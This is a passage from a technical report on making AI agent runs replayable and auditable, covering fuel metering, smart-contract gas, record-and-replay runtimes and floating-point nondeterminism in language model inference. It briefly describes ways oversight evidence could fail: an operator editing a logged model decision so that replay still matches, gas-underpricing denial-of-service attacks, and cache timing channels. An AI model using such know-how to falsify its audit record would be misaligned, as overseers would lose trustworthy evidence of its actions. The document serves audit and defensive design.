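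- **Relaxed vector instructions.** Vector instructions process several numbers at once. The relaxed versions may give different results on different processors in certain edge cases, so that each processor can use its fastest method. The host can require the same results everywhere, which is slower, or disable these instructions.
- **Memory growth.** A program's request for more memory can succeed on one machine and fail on another that is short of memory. The host can avoid this by allocating the maximum before the program starts.

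A developer has to choose these settings, because Wasmtime by default doesn't standardise NaN values and uses the fastest version of each relaxed instruction.

The stack needs a fixed limit as well, although Wasmtime's guide doesn't list it. A function that calls itself repeatedly uses more stack space each time, until the runtime stops it. Wasmtime's maximum stack size setting is only approximate, so a program with deeply nested calls could finish on one machine and fail on another.

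Version 3.0 of the WebAssembly standard, which Rossberg (2025) announced in September 2025, adds a deterministic profile. It specifies one result for every instruction that could otherwise give several, including the relaxed vector instructions and those that produce NaN values. Rossberg names blockchains and replayable systems as the intended uses. The profile is optional for runtimes and doesn't cover what host functions return.

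To reproduce a fuel count, an auditor also needs the same setup. The documentation of Crabbox, which uses Wasmtime fuel as a measurement, lists what must match, including the exact program and its arguments, the version and settings of Wasmtime, the compiler, the contents of any files, and every result from the host. The Wasmtime version matters because a new release could assign a different amount of fuel to the same operation, which would change where the program stops.

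### How DTVM makes smart contracts deterministic

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Each of these computers, or nodes, executes the contract and must reach the same result. Under a time limit, a fast node might accept a transaction that a slow one had abandoned. All nodes therefore have to agree on the gas used, even for a transaction that fails.

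*DTVM* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a runtime for smart contracts that builds on WebAssembly. The runtime compiles functions in the background while the contract is in use, first quickly and then with more optimisation. Two nodes may therefore run different machine code for the same contract, but the gas count must be the same on both.

In the quickly compiled code, DTVM reserves a processor register for the remaining gas. At the start of each stretch of code without branches, it subtracts the gas for the whole stretch and stops the contract if there isn't enough. A loop that needs 7 units per pass would therefore stop before the next pass if only 4 were left, as in the earlier example. In the optimised code, the gas count is an ordinary variable, and the compiler determines where to store it. Before calling a host function, DTVM saves the count to memory so that the host can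 deduct gas for its own work, then reloads it afterwards.

The rest of the design removes differences between machines:

- Every contract gets a call stack of fixed size, such as 8 MB, and a maximum call depth, such as 1,024. DTVM checks for overflow before each call, so a node with more memory can't go deeper than the others.
- A function may have at most 1,024 parameters and 10,240 local variables.
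- Contracts can't read the system clock or draw ordinary random numbers. Host functions use data from the blockchain instead, which is the same for every node.
- Errors such as division by zero belong to a fixed list. Each one stops the contract immediately, and the rules define how much gas the contract has used by then.
- DTVM checks the contract before it compiles any of it, in a fixed order, and rejects it at the first violation. Otherwise, a node could discover an invalid function only when someone called it, after other nodes had already rejected the contract.

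Zhou and colleagues report that execution was deterministic across processor architectures in all the scenarios they tested. An agent runtime could adopt most of these rules, but an agent needs outside data that isn't already on a shared ledger. The runtime would have to record the results of its host functions instead of banning the sources of that data.

### Running code that a model has just written

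Fuel is useful for coding agents because they often run code that nobody has reviewed. They usually run it through a shell, which can give the code wide access to files and the network. A harness can instead give the model a WebAssembly compiler and no shell, and run the compiled program under a fuel limit. If the model writes an endless loop, the program traps after the same number of operations on every run.

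A trap can still interrupt the program between two writes and leave a file half-finished. A timeout can too, but at a different place on each run. With fuel, the replay stops between the same two writes, so the auditor sees the same half-finished file.

This design also makes the log more informative than a log of shell commands. Such a log records only the text of each command, and a command may start other programs that touch files not named in it. Here, the program can open only the directories that the harness grants it, so the logged grants show which files the code could have changed.

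In exchange, the agent loses many ordinary tools. Test suites often need a shell, and packages that run scripts during installation may not work. The compiler runs outside the sandbox, so the harness also has to stop the model's code from executing during compilation.

### When the price of an operation is wrong

A fuel limit restricts running time only roughly, because operations that use the same amount of fuel can take very different amounts of time. In the version of Wasmtime's source code described above, copying a large block of memory uses one unit of fuel, the same as adding two numbers. Newer documentation, Wasmtime's *Struct VariableOperatorCost*, lists additional fuel use for each byte copied and each page of memory requested.

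Calls to the host are harder to meter. A program can use a few units of fuel to ask the host to wait for an hour. According to Wasmtime's documentation, neither fuel nor epochs can interrupt a program that is waiting for the host. The harness still needs a clock to enforce limits on these waits, such as the thirty-second limit on the supplier register. It can keep the run replayable by logging the outcome, "reply received" or "timed out", as an input.

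Attackers can exploit incorrect prices on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. Its developers timed each operation on one machine and set its price in gas so that one unit represented about a microsecond of computation. *Empirically Analyzing Ethereum's Gas Mechanism*, published in 2019, compared these prices with actual execution times, using a terabyte of traces from two test systems.

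*Empirically Analyzing Ethereum's Gas Mechanism* found that the slow operations included looking up an account's balance or code size, because these lookups have to search the blockchain's stored data.

These searches also take longer as the blockchain grows. *The Economics of Smart Contracts* (2019) tracked a standard contract whose gas cost stayed the same while its execution time increased. A price that was right at first therefore becomes too low. An attacker can fill transactions with underpriced operations and keep every node busy for a long time while paying little. Perez and Livshits demonstrated such denial-of-service attacks, according to *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026), and Ethereum has changed its gas prices repeatedly.

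*An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum* (2017) proposes making an operation's gas price depend on how many times the transaction has already executed it. Every node counts the same executions, so the gas count stays deterministic, which it would not if the price depended on each node's measured running time.

Prices that suit one resource can also be wrong for another. Some systems, called rollups, execute transactions away from the main blockchain and produce a cryptographic proof that the results are correct. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) measured how many processor cycles this proof requires per unit of gas. The median across ordinary operations was 369. For MODEXP, a built-in function for arithmetic on large numbers, it was 2,962, about eight times higher. Some operations that write to storage needed about one cycle or less. An attacker could therefore use MODEXP to buy a lot of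 proving work cheaply.

A single number can't reflect computation, storage and proving costs equally well. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* finds that the mix of resources workloads use varies over time and between blockchains, and argues for charging for each resource separately.

A simpler option for a company that runs its own agents is to set a generous clock limit as an emergency stop alongside the fuel limit. If the clock stops a run, the recorder could log the fuel used so far, and a replay could use that amount as its budget.

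### Fuel, tokens and money

Besides fuel, agents often have budgets for tokens or money, which limit different things. A token budget limits how much text the model reads and writes. In a replay, the harness gets the recorded text and token counts, so the run reaches the limit at the same step. In a rerun, the model may write a longer answer and reach the limit earlier. A spending limit also depends on the provider's prices, so the recorder has to save those.

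Similarly, every node calculates the same amount of gas for a transaction, but the fee also depends on the price per unit of gas, which changes with demand.

None of these budgets limits the harm an agent can do. The invoice agent can send €4,180 to the wrong account using very little fuel and few tokens. Preventing that requires a separate rule about which accounts it may pay and how much.

### Why a program without a clock can't time its neighbours

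Removing clocks for the sake of replay also makes it harder to use one program to extract secrets from another. Programs on a shared server use the same hardware, and an attacker running one of them can sometimes infer another's secrets from how long operations take, a leak called a timing channel. For example, the attacker can fill the processor's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data, let the victim's program run, and then time new reads of the attacker's own data. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the victim's program used, and that can reveal an encryption key.

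Aviram, Hu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Determinating Timing Channels in Compute Clouds* that the attacker needs a reference clock. Hiding the system clock isn't enough, because a program can start a second thread that only counts, then time an operation by reading the count before and after it. Determinator, the operating system described earlier, prevents this by letting threads exchange data only at points the program fixes in advance. The count a thread receives then depends on the program, not on elapsed time.

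Fuel is compatible with this rule. In Determinator, a parent process can give a child an instruction limit and regain control if the child enters an endless loop, without learning how much time the loop took. An epoch limit would reveal something about time, because a program that saved its progress could later see how far it got before it was interrupted.

Deterland, presented in Wu and Ford's *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015), applies the idea to virtual machines running unmodified operating systems such as Linux. It advances the virtual machine's clock according to the number of instructions executed. It also holds incoming and outgoing data until the end of a fixed interval, so that a message's exact timing reveals less. In some configurations, the overhead was below 10% for programs that mainly compute or can tolerate delays. Interactive programs slowed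 down more.

Someone outside the system can still time a whole job, and its duration may depend on secret data. Aviram and colleagues suggest returning results only at set times, such as once a second, which limits this leak but doesn't remove it. Their design doesn't address leaks through a customer's communication with a cloud service. If an agent's code can use the network, it can get the time from a remote server, or send one message before an operation and another afterwards so an accomplice can measure the gap. Deterland limits the precision of both methods, but a fuel limit alone doesn't restrict either.

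## Agent runtimes that log and replay model and tool calls

Most agent replay tools in 2026 treat the language model as external to the program they record, along with the databases, web services and everything else the harness calls. The runtime stores each response when it first arrives and returns the stored copy during replay.

Programmers already used recording and replay to test web software. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a typical version for agents. While recording, the cagent tool passes each request to the model provider and saves the request and response in a text file called a cassette. During replay, it compares each new request with those in the cassette and returns the matching response without using the network.

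### Matching a request to its stored response

The runtime needs to recognise requests it has seen before, and a common method is to store each response under a hash of its request. Nakajima's runtime, ActiveGraph, hashes the whole model request, including the instructions, the user's messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format, so changing one character changes the hash. For a tool call, it uses the tool's name and a hash of the arguments.

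For the run in which the invoice agent paid €4,180, the main entries might look like this (the shortened hashes are invented):

| Step | Request | Hash | Stored response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Instructions, invoice and date, to the model | 7be2 | "Run both checks" |
| 4 | Purchase order number, to the order database | 19c4 | An order for €4,180 |
| 5 | Supplier's name, to the supplier register | a03d | The account on file |
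| 7 | The earlier prompt plus both findings, to the model | e51f | "Pay" |
| 9 | Amount, account and reference, to the bank | 40d8 | "Accepted" |

The runtime also logs the invoice fetched at step 1. It has to separately log the date, the random payment reference and the order in which the workers finished, because none of these involves a request to an outside service.

In a replay, the runtime gives the harness the recorded invoice and date. The harness builds its first prompt, and the runtime hashes it, gets 7be2 and returns "Run both checks". The runtime matches the two lookups and the second prompt in the same way. When the harness sends the payment order, the runtime finds 40d8 and returns "Accepted" without making a payment.

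Suppose a developer changes how Worker A writes its finding, from "€4,180" to "4180.00 EUR". Steps 3 to 5 still match. At step 7 the prompt contains the new wording, so its hash is no longer e51f and the runtime has no recorded response to return. From the position of this first divergence, the developer can tell that the change took effect after the lookups and before the second prompt. The runtime should also keep the full request, because a hash can't show which characters differ.

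Some differences between requests are harmless. OpenAI's service gives every tool call a new random identifier, which would break the match, so Docker's tool converts these identifiers to a standard form before comparing requests. Rules like this need care because one that ignored every long number would also ignore a changed account number.

An agent may also send the same request twice and get two different answers, but a plain lookup by hash would return the same answer both times. Bernstein's *deterministic replay* describes a queue of recorded answers for each distinct request, so if the original run received A and then B, the replay does too. The runtime treats a third request as a failure because the record holds only two answers.

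Replay also changes the timing, because both stored replies come back almost at once. Worker A may now finish first, in which case the prompt at step 7 lists the findings in the wrong order and matches no recorded prompt. The runtime has to enforce the recorded order unless the harness already lists the findings in a fixed order.

### Recording at the network

A proxy, a program that relays messages between the agent and the network, can record the agent's traffic without changes to the agent. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, which records this way and blocks all outgoing network access during replay. The agent's own program runs again during replay, and the proxy answers its requests from the recording. The tool's documentation, *agrepl* (Taiwrash), sums up the method as "Replay is a lookup, not a re-execution," which is true only of the model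 and the outside services.

Mudasiru tested agrepl with 250 replays across five workloads and reports a replay fidelity of 1.0 and a median reduction of 98.3% in the time per step. Replay is faster because the proxy returns recorded responses instead of waiting for a model or a remote server.

When a replay returns stored responses, the fidelity score mainly measures how well the recorder works. A perfect score means that the proxy found the right response each time and returned it intact. Replay doesn't test whether the model would give the same answer again.

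A proxy also can't record anything that doesn't cross the network. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Chronicle's developers said that local document retrieval, memory access and tools inside the agent's process may never send a network request. For the invoice agent, a proxy could record six of the nine inputs, but not the date, the random reference or the order of the threads. If the harness writes today's date into the prompt, a replay tomorrow will produce a different first request, and the proxy can match it to the recorded one only if it ignores the date.

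Network records can also show more calls than the agent made, because a library may retry a failed request several times. *NovaFabric* records both the logical call and the network attempts, and marks the attempts as parts of that call. Recordings from before it made this distinction can still show double the number of model calls.

### ActiveGraph: computing the agent's state from its log

ActiveGraph goes further than storing responses. Nakajima built it on event sourcing, a database technique in which a program stores every change and computes its current state from them, much as a bank can compute a balance from a list of transactions. The changes are called events, and the log that holds them is append-only, meaning that the runtime adds events but never alters old ones. If $G_k$ is the state after event $e_k$, then

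$$G_k = \text{apply}(G_{k-1}, e_k)$$

In ActiveGraph, the state is a graph of objects, such as an invoice or a finding, and the relations between them. Model calls, tool results and changes to the agent's rules are all events. Each event records its type, content and time, who or what produced it, and usually a pointer to the event that caused it. An auditor can follow these pointers back from the payment to the model's proposal, the two findings and the invoice.

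The agent runs through pieces of code that Nakajima calls behaviors, with no central script. Each behavior waits for particular changes in the graph. A new invoice could trigger a behavior that asks the model which checks to make. Two findings attached to the same invoice could trigger another that asks whether to pay. Each behavior adds events, which may trigger further behaviors.

#### The rules for an agent's code

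For a replay to work, a behavior must do the same thing whenever it receives the same inputs. Nakajima therefore bans behaviors from reading clocks, random numbers and fresh identifiers directly. They may reach files, networks and models only through the runtime's functions, and they may not depend on global variables that change between uses. Model calls are deterministic only on replay, when the runtime supplies the stored response.

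ActiveGraph doesn't check these rules when the code first runs. It relies on replay, which has two modes:

- **Permissive replay** restores the events from the log and supplies stored responses where the hashes match. If someone has edited a prompt, the runtime calls the model live and adds the answer as a new event. This is the default when loading a run.
- **Strict replay** runs the behaviors again and compares each event they produce with the recorded one. It stops at the first difference and names the event.

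A behavior that directly reads the clock passes a permissive replay but fails a strict one. Nakajima calls a successful strict replay "a proof that the run is reproducible", which slightly overstates the result, because a behavior that reads only the date will also pass a strict replay on the same day. Repeating the test on another day and another machine is safer.

*ESAA* (2026) applies event sourcing to coding agents and reports two case studies, one with 9 tasks and 49 events, the other with four concurrent agents, 50 tasks and 86 events. In both, replaying the log rebuilt a state with the expected hash, which shows that the log is sufficient to reconstruct the project's state. This is a weaker test than running the agents' code again, because it doesn't show whether the code would write the same log given the same inputs.

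#### What the demonstration shows

ActiveGraph comes with a demonstration in which an agent investigates three fictional companies for an investor. The agent writes questions, searches documents, extracts claims and produces a memo on each company. A run makes 103 model calls and 48 tool calls and records 671 events. Two runs produce byte-identical logs.

All of those model and tool responses come from a file supplied with the software, so the demonstration needs no internet connection or account with a model provider. It is good evidence that the runtime repeats its own steps exactly, but it provides none about a live model. Nakajima describes the contribution as an architecture. He does not claim that agents built on ActiveGraph do their tasks better, and he reports no comparison of task results.

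He also lists gaps in the runtime. It has to replay a log in full, even one with a million events, because it can't yet start from a saved intermediate state. It doesn't settle the order of events when several machines write to the log at once. And because behaviors trigger one another, a run can loop, so ActiveGraph limits events, model calls, cost and elapsed time. The time limit can stop the same run at different points on different attempts, a problem that fuel avoids.

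Other runtimes use event sourcing mainly to recover from crashes. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for coding agents, reports that saving an event takes less than a millisecond and recovering from a crash takes less than 20 milliseconds. Both times are much shorter than a model's response time.

### Branching a run at a chosen event

Because the log determines the state at every point, ActiveGraph can start a new run from the middle of an old one, which Nakajima calls a fork. The new run copies the events up to the chosen point, takes all earlier model and tool responses from the record, and makes live calls from there. If a developer changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, they pay only for the model calls from step 150 onwards. The runtime can then list the objects and relations that differ between the two runs.

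*L3M* (2026) describes a runtime in which replaying, rewinding and forking are the same operation, a computation over a longer or shorter part of one log.

The auditor can use a fork to change one input and test whether it caused an outcome. To learn whether the stale account number led to the payment, the auditor could fork the invoice run just before step 5 and supply the correct number. The model would then generate a new answer at step 7 instead of replaying the logged one. Because that answer could vary between runs, the auditor would have to compare many runs of each version.

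Forking is also risky for an agent that moves money. After the chosen point, the new run makes real tool calls, so if the model proposes the payment again, the harness will send the bank a second request to pay €4,180. The developer has to replace the bank with a test version before forking.

### NovaFabric's five replay modes

*NovaFabric* names five kinds of replay and states what each guarantees:

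| Mode | What it does | Runs the agent's code again? | What the user can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic | Displays the record | No | Works on every recording |
| Semantic | Scores recorded responses by text similarity | No | A comparison of wording, not of meaning |
| Exact | Checks for a fixed software environment and a seed on every model call | No | A report on whether the run is eligible for exact replay |
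| Mocked | Runs the recorded command with stored model and tool results | Yes | Any divergence stops the replay by default |
| Intervention | Runs it with some responses replaced | Yes | Replaced model responses reach the program, but replaced tool results only change the output record |

The name "exact" is misleading because this mode executes nothing, and *NovaFabric* does not claim to reproduce a hosted model's output byte for byte. An auditor who wants to test whether the harness would take the same actions needs the mocked mode.

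Mocked replay stops with an error if the program makes a call that has no stored response or finishes without using every stored response. The second check is needed because, if the harness had lost the code for the register lookup, every remaining request might still match, and the unused response would be the only sign that a call was missing.

Users can continue a replay after a divergence, and the tool notes each divergence. When a replay continues this way, some model calls that the replay software doesn't support go to the real provider, so part of the output may be new rather than replayed.

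Mocked replay can reproduce the results of ordinary Python tools only if the operator chose a fuller recording level than the default before the run. The default level keeps only a hash of each result, and the result can't be recovered from the hash. Mocked replay also doesn't accept recordings that began inside an agent framework, because they contain no command to run.

### Testing new code against an old incident

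A full replay reproduces a mistake but can't test a fix to the tool that caused it, because the replay uses the tool's recorded output instead of running the tool. Chawla and Koul's Chronicle supports what they call cut-point replay, in which the developer chooses which calls come from the record and which run live with new code.

In one incident, an agent sent an invoice payment in the wrong currency. To test a new currency check, Chronicle returns the model's first response from the record, so the agent requests the faulty payment again. The payment tool then runs live with the check, and the test passes if the check blocks the payment. The team can keep the recording and rerun the test after every later code change.

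Chronicle numbers the calls to each model or tool, so the second call to a model gets that model's second recorded response. The replay stops if the new code makes more or fewer of the calls answered from the record than the original run did. The count can't detect a change of order. For example, a harness that checked the account only after sending the payment would make the same number of calls as one that checked it first.

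Chawla and Koul's tests rejected the faulty tool and accepted the corrected tool and harmless edits for all six recorded incidents. A comparison test that took every response from the record rejected all three versions because the recorded result was always the unsafe one.

They then automatically made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing ">" with "≥". The cut-point tests caught 51 and the comparison test caught none. Of the 141 that neither caught, 110 made no difference to the recorded case. The other 31 altered details that the tests deliberately ignored, but the changed tools still blocked the unsafe action. A recording tests the tool on only one input, so a fix that works for an invoice in dollars could still fail for one in yen.

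The same people wrote the incidents, the corrections and the tests, so the results show that the mechanism works but are weak evidence of how many faults it would catch in practice. They also replaced the model with a program that always gives the same answer. With a real model, any call that the developer leaves live could vary from one test to the next.

Chronicle doesn't record tool calls made in parallel. To use it, the invoice agent would need a small change so that its two workers take turns.

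### When a prompt changes

If a developer adds a sentence to the invoice agent's instructions, every model request changes, because every prompt contains those instructions. None of the stored model responses match any more.

Strict replay in ActiveGraph and mocked replay in *NovaFabric* both take the cautious approach and stop. Laminar's *How Debugger Caching Works* describes a tool that calls the model live instead. This is convenient for a developer who wants to see what the new prompt does, but the run is partly a rerun from that point on.

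Docker advises deleting the recording and making a new one when an agent's instructions change significantly, but it also suggests trying a hundred versions of an agent against one recording. If a version changes what the model reads, its request should not match the recording. If the tool matched it anyway, the developer would see the model's answer to the old instructions.

A model that runs live during a replay may also call tools in a different order from the recording. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an insurance-style agent that reads a policy before a submission instead of after it. If the replay returned tool results in their recorded order, the agent would get the wrong document. The paper proposes matching each call by its arguments and by the state of a simulated session. The state matters because if the agent makes a payment after checking an account,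 the next check should show it.

An audit should not ignore the order of calls, since a check made after the payment is useless. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) offers a reasonable compromise. Until the developer intervenes, its replay returns a stored result only if the request's position and content both match the record. After that, everything runs live. The guarantee covers only the part before the intervention, and it holds only if the agent's own code is deterministic and the developer has reset or isolated any outside state the agent uses.

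### Keeping a replay from paying twice

A replay that returns a bank's stored reply doesn't need to contact the bank. Calls can still reach outside systems if the runtime fails to match them to a stored reply or the developer deliberately left them live. agrepl prevents this by cutting off the network during replay. *NovaFabric* reports network connections but doesn't block them, and relies on permissions for each type of tool.

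Under those permissions, a tool that changes nothing may always run. Tools that only read data need the user's consent, as do tools that write it. External side effects, such as sending a payment, require separate consent. If *NovaFabric* can't classify a call, it labels the call unknown and refuses it unless the user allows unknown changes. Every call through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, counts as unknown, even if it only looks something up.

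These permissions depend on correct labels. If a programmer mislabels the payment tool as read-only, consent to read data also lets it make payments. Chawla and Koul's simpler advice is to point any destructive tool at a sandbox whenever it runs live.

### A crash between paying and recording the payment

Suppose the bank accepts the €4,180 payment, but the machine running the invoice agent loses power before it logs the reply. After the restart, the log contains the payment order but no reply, so the agent can't tell from the log whether the payment went through. It may pay twice if it sends the order again, or leave the invoice unpaid if it doesn't.

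Companies had this problem long before they had agents, and many handle it with durable execution, software that lets a long-running program continue after a crash. Temporal, a durable execution platform, divides a program into a deterministic workflow, which for an agent would be the harness, and activities, which are calls to outside systems, including language models. Temporal saves each activity's result in a log called the event history.

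If a machine fails after the two lookups, another machine runs the harness from the beginning. When the harness calls an activity that the history records as complete, Temporal returns the saved result, so the company doesn't pay for the first model call again. The second machine soon reaches step 7, which has no saved result, and continues live from there.

Recovery is harder when an activity, such as a payment, finishes without reporting back. According to Temporal's *Activity Definition*, the history records an activity's outcome only when the activity returns a result or an error. Temporal can't detect a lost report directly. Instead, according to its *Activity Execution*, it waits for a time limit to pass and then treats the activity as timed out. If the settings allow retries, it tries the payment again.

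The solution requires the bank's help. The harness attaches an idempotency key, a unique label, to the payment request. The bank stores the key with the payment and ignores any later request with the same key. Temporal suggests building the key from the run and activity identifiers, a combination that stays the same across retries but differs between runs.

The invoice agent's random payment reference could defeat this. If the payment activity generates the reference, a retry will generate a new one, and a bank that checks for duplicates by reference will treat the two as separate payments. The harness should generate the reference before the activity runs, using a function that saves the result in the history. If the bank doesn't support such keys, the agent would have to check the account statement for the payment, or ask a person, before trying again.

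Temporal guarantees that an activity with retries "will be observed as completed exactly once", although it may have run several times. The history can therefore show one completed payment when the bank has made two, so an auditor can confirm the number of payments only from the bank's own records.

*L3M* reduces the doubt by logging each action before starting it. After a crash, the log shows that a payment may be under way. But *L3M* states that "What this recovers is the conversation", and the log doesn't show whether the money left the account.

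### When new code meets an old log

Temporal compares the replayed harness with the history step by step. If the developer has added a fraud check before the order database lookup, the harness requests the fraud check where the history records the lookup, and Temporal stops the run with a nondeterminism error. One of Temporal's tutorials has the reader break a research agent this way. The usual workaround is to restart the agent from a point before the change, which discards model calls the company has already paid for.

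Temporal's *Versioning* describes one remedy, called patching. The developer keeps the old code next to the new and adds a function that records a marker in the history of each new run. During a replay, runs with the marker follow the new code and runs without it follow the old. Once no unfinished run needs the old code, the developer removes it.

The other remedy is to keep whole versions of the code separate. Temporal's *Worker Versioning* explains that a pinned run stays on the version where it began until it finishes. Worker Versioning became generally available on 30 March 2026 (Chavis, 2026, *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New*).

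Both remedies serve runs that are still in progress. An auditor usually arrives after the run has finished, when the developer may have deleted the old branch of a patch or shut down the last machine with the old version. To keep June's payments replayable in December, the company has to archive the harness and its libraries along with the log. Chronicle's advice to make a new recording when the number of calls changes is sensible for a test, but the company should keep the original recording as evidence of what happened.

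During replay, Temporal matches activities by type and identifier but doesn't compare their arguments. If a developer changed the account number that the harness passes to the payment activity, the replay would continue without an error and return the bank's old "Accepted". This is useful for keeping programs running through an update, but for an audit, somebody has to compare the arguments separately, which is possible because the history contains them.

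### What stored responses leave unproved

Matching hashes don't prove that the model wrote the logged responses. If the model answered "Hold for review" at step 7, and the operator changed it to "Pay" and adjusted the later entries to fit, every request would still match, because the hashes identify only the harness's requests. ActiveGraph's demonstration and Chronicle's tests both repeat perfectly without any language model, so a perfect replay isn't evidence that one was involved.

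The model name in the log comes from the request, so it shows which model the harness requested, not necessarily which one responded. The provider may have changed the model behind that name or passed the request to another model.

Replaying a session with stored model text can confirm that the recorded actions lead to the recorded result, such as a set of edited files or a payment order. Checking whether the named model wrote that text requires recomputing it, which gives a clear answer only if the model's output repeats bit for bit. *reproducible agent trajectory*, an essay about checking coding agents, argues that anyone who replays a session on another machine can "confirm the agent's reasoning", which overstates what a replay of stored text can show.

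## Making a language model's output bit-for-bit reproducible

An auditor who resubmits the prompt from step 7 of the invoice run may get "Hold for review" where the log has "Pay", even if nobody has altered the log. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this, because rounding in the model's arithmetic can still shift the scores.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the scale. Take a computer that keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,230 + 4 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240:

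$$(1230 + 4) + 4 \to 1230 \qquad\qquad 1230 + (4 + 4) \to 1240$$

Language models often use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the result is 1.0078125 if the computer adds the two small numbers first, and exactly 1 if it adds 0.0016 to 1 first. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same bits. But FP32 only makes rounding errors smaller, and when the numbers are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order changes the last bits in both formats.

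Longer sums have more possible results. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times, added them up after each shuffle, and got 102 different results.

### How server load changes the order

Thinking Machines points out that the GPU routines that generate text almost never have parallel cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, though this is a common explanation for why output varies between runs. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time.

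The batch, the group of requests that the server processes together, varies in size. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum, often of thousands of products. A large batch has enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, that would leave many cores idle, so the routine may split each sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and then add the partial results. Both methods are repeatable, but they round at different points.

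Thinking Machines showed that the result for one row in a matrix multiplication can depend on how many other rows are processed with it. Multiplying the first row of a matrix alone by a second matrix gave a different result for that row than multiplying all 2,048 rows together, although repeating either calculation gives the same result each time.

The content of other people's requests doesn't enter the calculation. It is enough that their number changes.

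### How one token changes the rest

A tiny change in the scores affects the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run with the same prompt gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the decoder chose "have" instead.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the two highest-scoring tokens nearly tie. The chosen token can flip between two runs only if the gap between the two highest scores changes by more than its original size. Of 2.6 million positions, about 1% had a gap below 0.1, which means that the top token was at most 11% more probable than the next. About one in 10,000 had a gap below 0.001.

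Long outputs give many chances for a flip. If each token flips with probability $p$, the chance of at least one flip in $L$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at one in 1,000, the formula gives about 10% for a 100-token reply and 63% for a 1,000-token reply. Cooper and colleagues used this formula and the measured gaps to predict how many problems would get different outputs on different GPUs. Their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates, which is close for such a simple model.

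Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server that batched them as they arrived. Many outputs matched those from the first run for hundreds of tokens, and some for all 512. But once an output had diverged, it usually differed again almost immediately.

### How much the variation affects results

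Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero in 12 settings, one for each combination of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests). The table shows the standard deviations across the 12 settings on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

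| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Output length, BF16 | Output length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 211 tokens | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 0 | 119 tokens | 0 |

The abstract reports a variation in accuracy of up to 9% and a difference of up to 9,000 tokens. The 9% is a standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 settings, so the best and worst settings must have been at least 17 points apart. However, the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500 set, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points in BF16, even though more than 90% of its outputs diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

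Averaging many runs at a higher temperature reduces the effect but doesn't always remove it. The standard deviation of the first model's average accuracy across six settings was 1.7 points with 16 runs per AIME problem and 0.4 points with 64.

Server load alone can change a language model's answers. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of server load. The model's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, while its overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. This variation hardly matters to someone comparing models, but it matters to an auditor investigating a particular payment if it changed the agent's decision about that payment.

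The variation can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, a server generates answers, and a separate training program recomputes the probability of each token in them. If the two programs round differently, the model being trained differs slightly from the one that generated the answers. Xin and colleagues tested a training recipe known to fail in BF16. With ordinary software, the model's average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. When the server and training program matched bit for bit, training remained stable through step 600 and the reward reached 0.843. This gives AI developers a reason to build reproducible systems even if no auditor requires them.

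### Fixing the order of every sum

In September 2025, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

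Batch-invariant routines add the numbers for one request in an order that doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch. When these replaced the original addition routines, all 1,000 texts came out identical.

Most of a model's operations treat each number separately, so the batch normally doesn't affect them. Thinking Machines had to change three operations that add numbers together.

**Normalisation.** The model regularly rescales the list of numbers that represents each token. A common method, RMSNorm, divides each number by the root mean square of the list, which requires a sum of squares:

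$$y_j = \frac{w_j\, x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the list and $w_j$ is a learned weight. The fix is to have one core compute each token's whole sum, whatever the batch size. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but the operation is short anyway.

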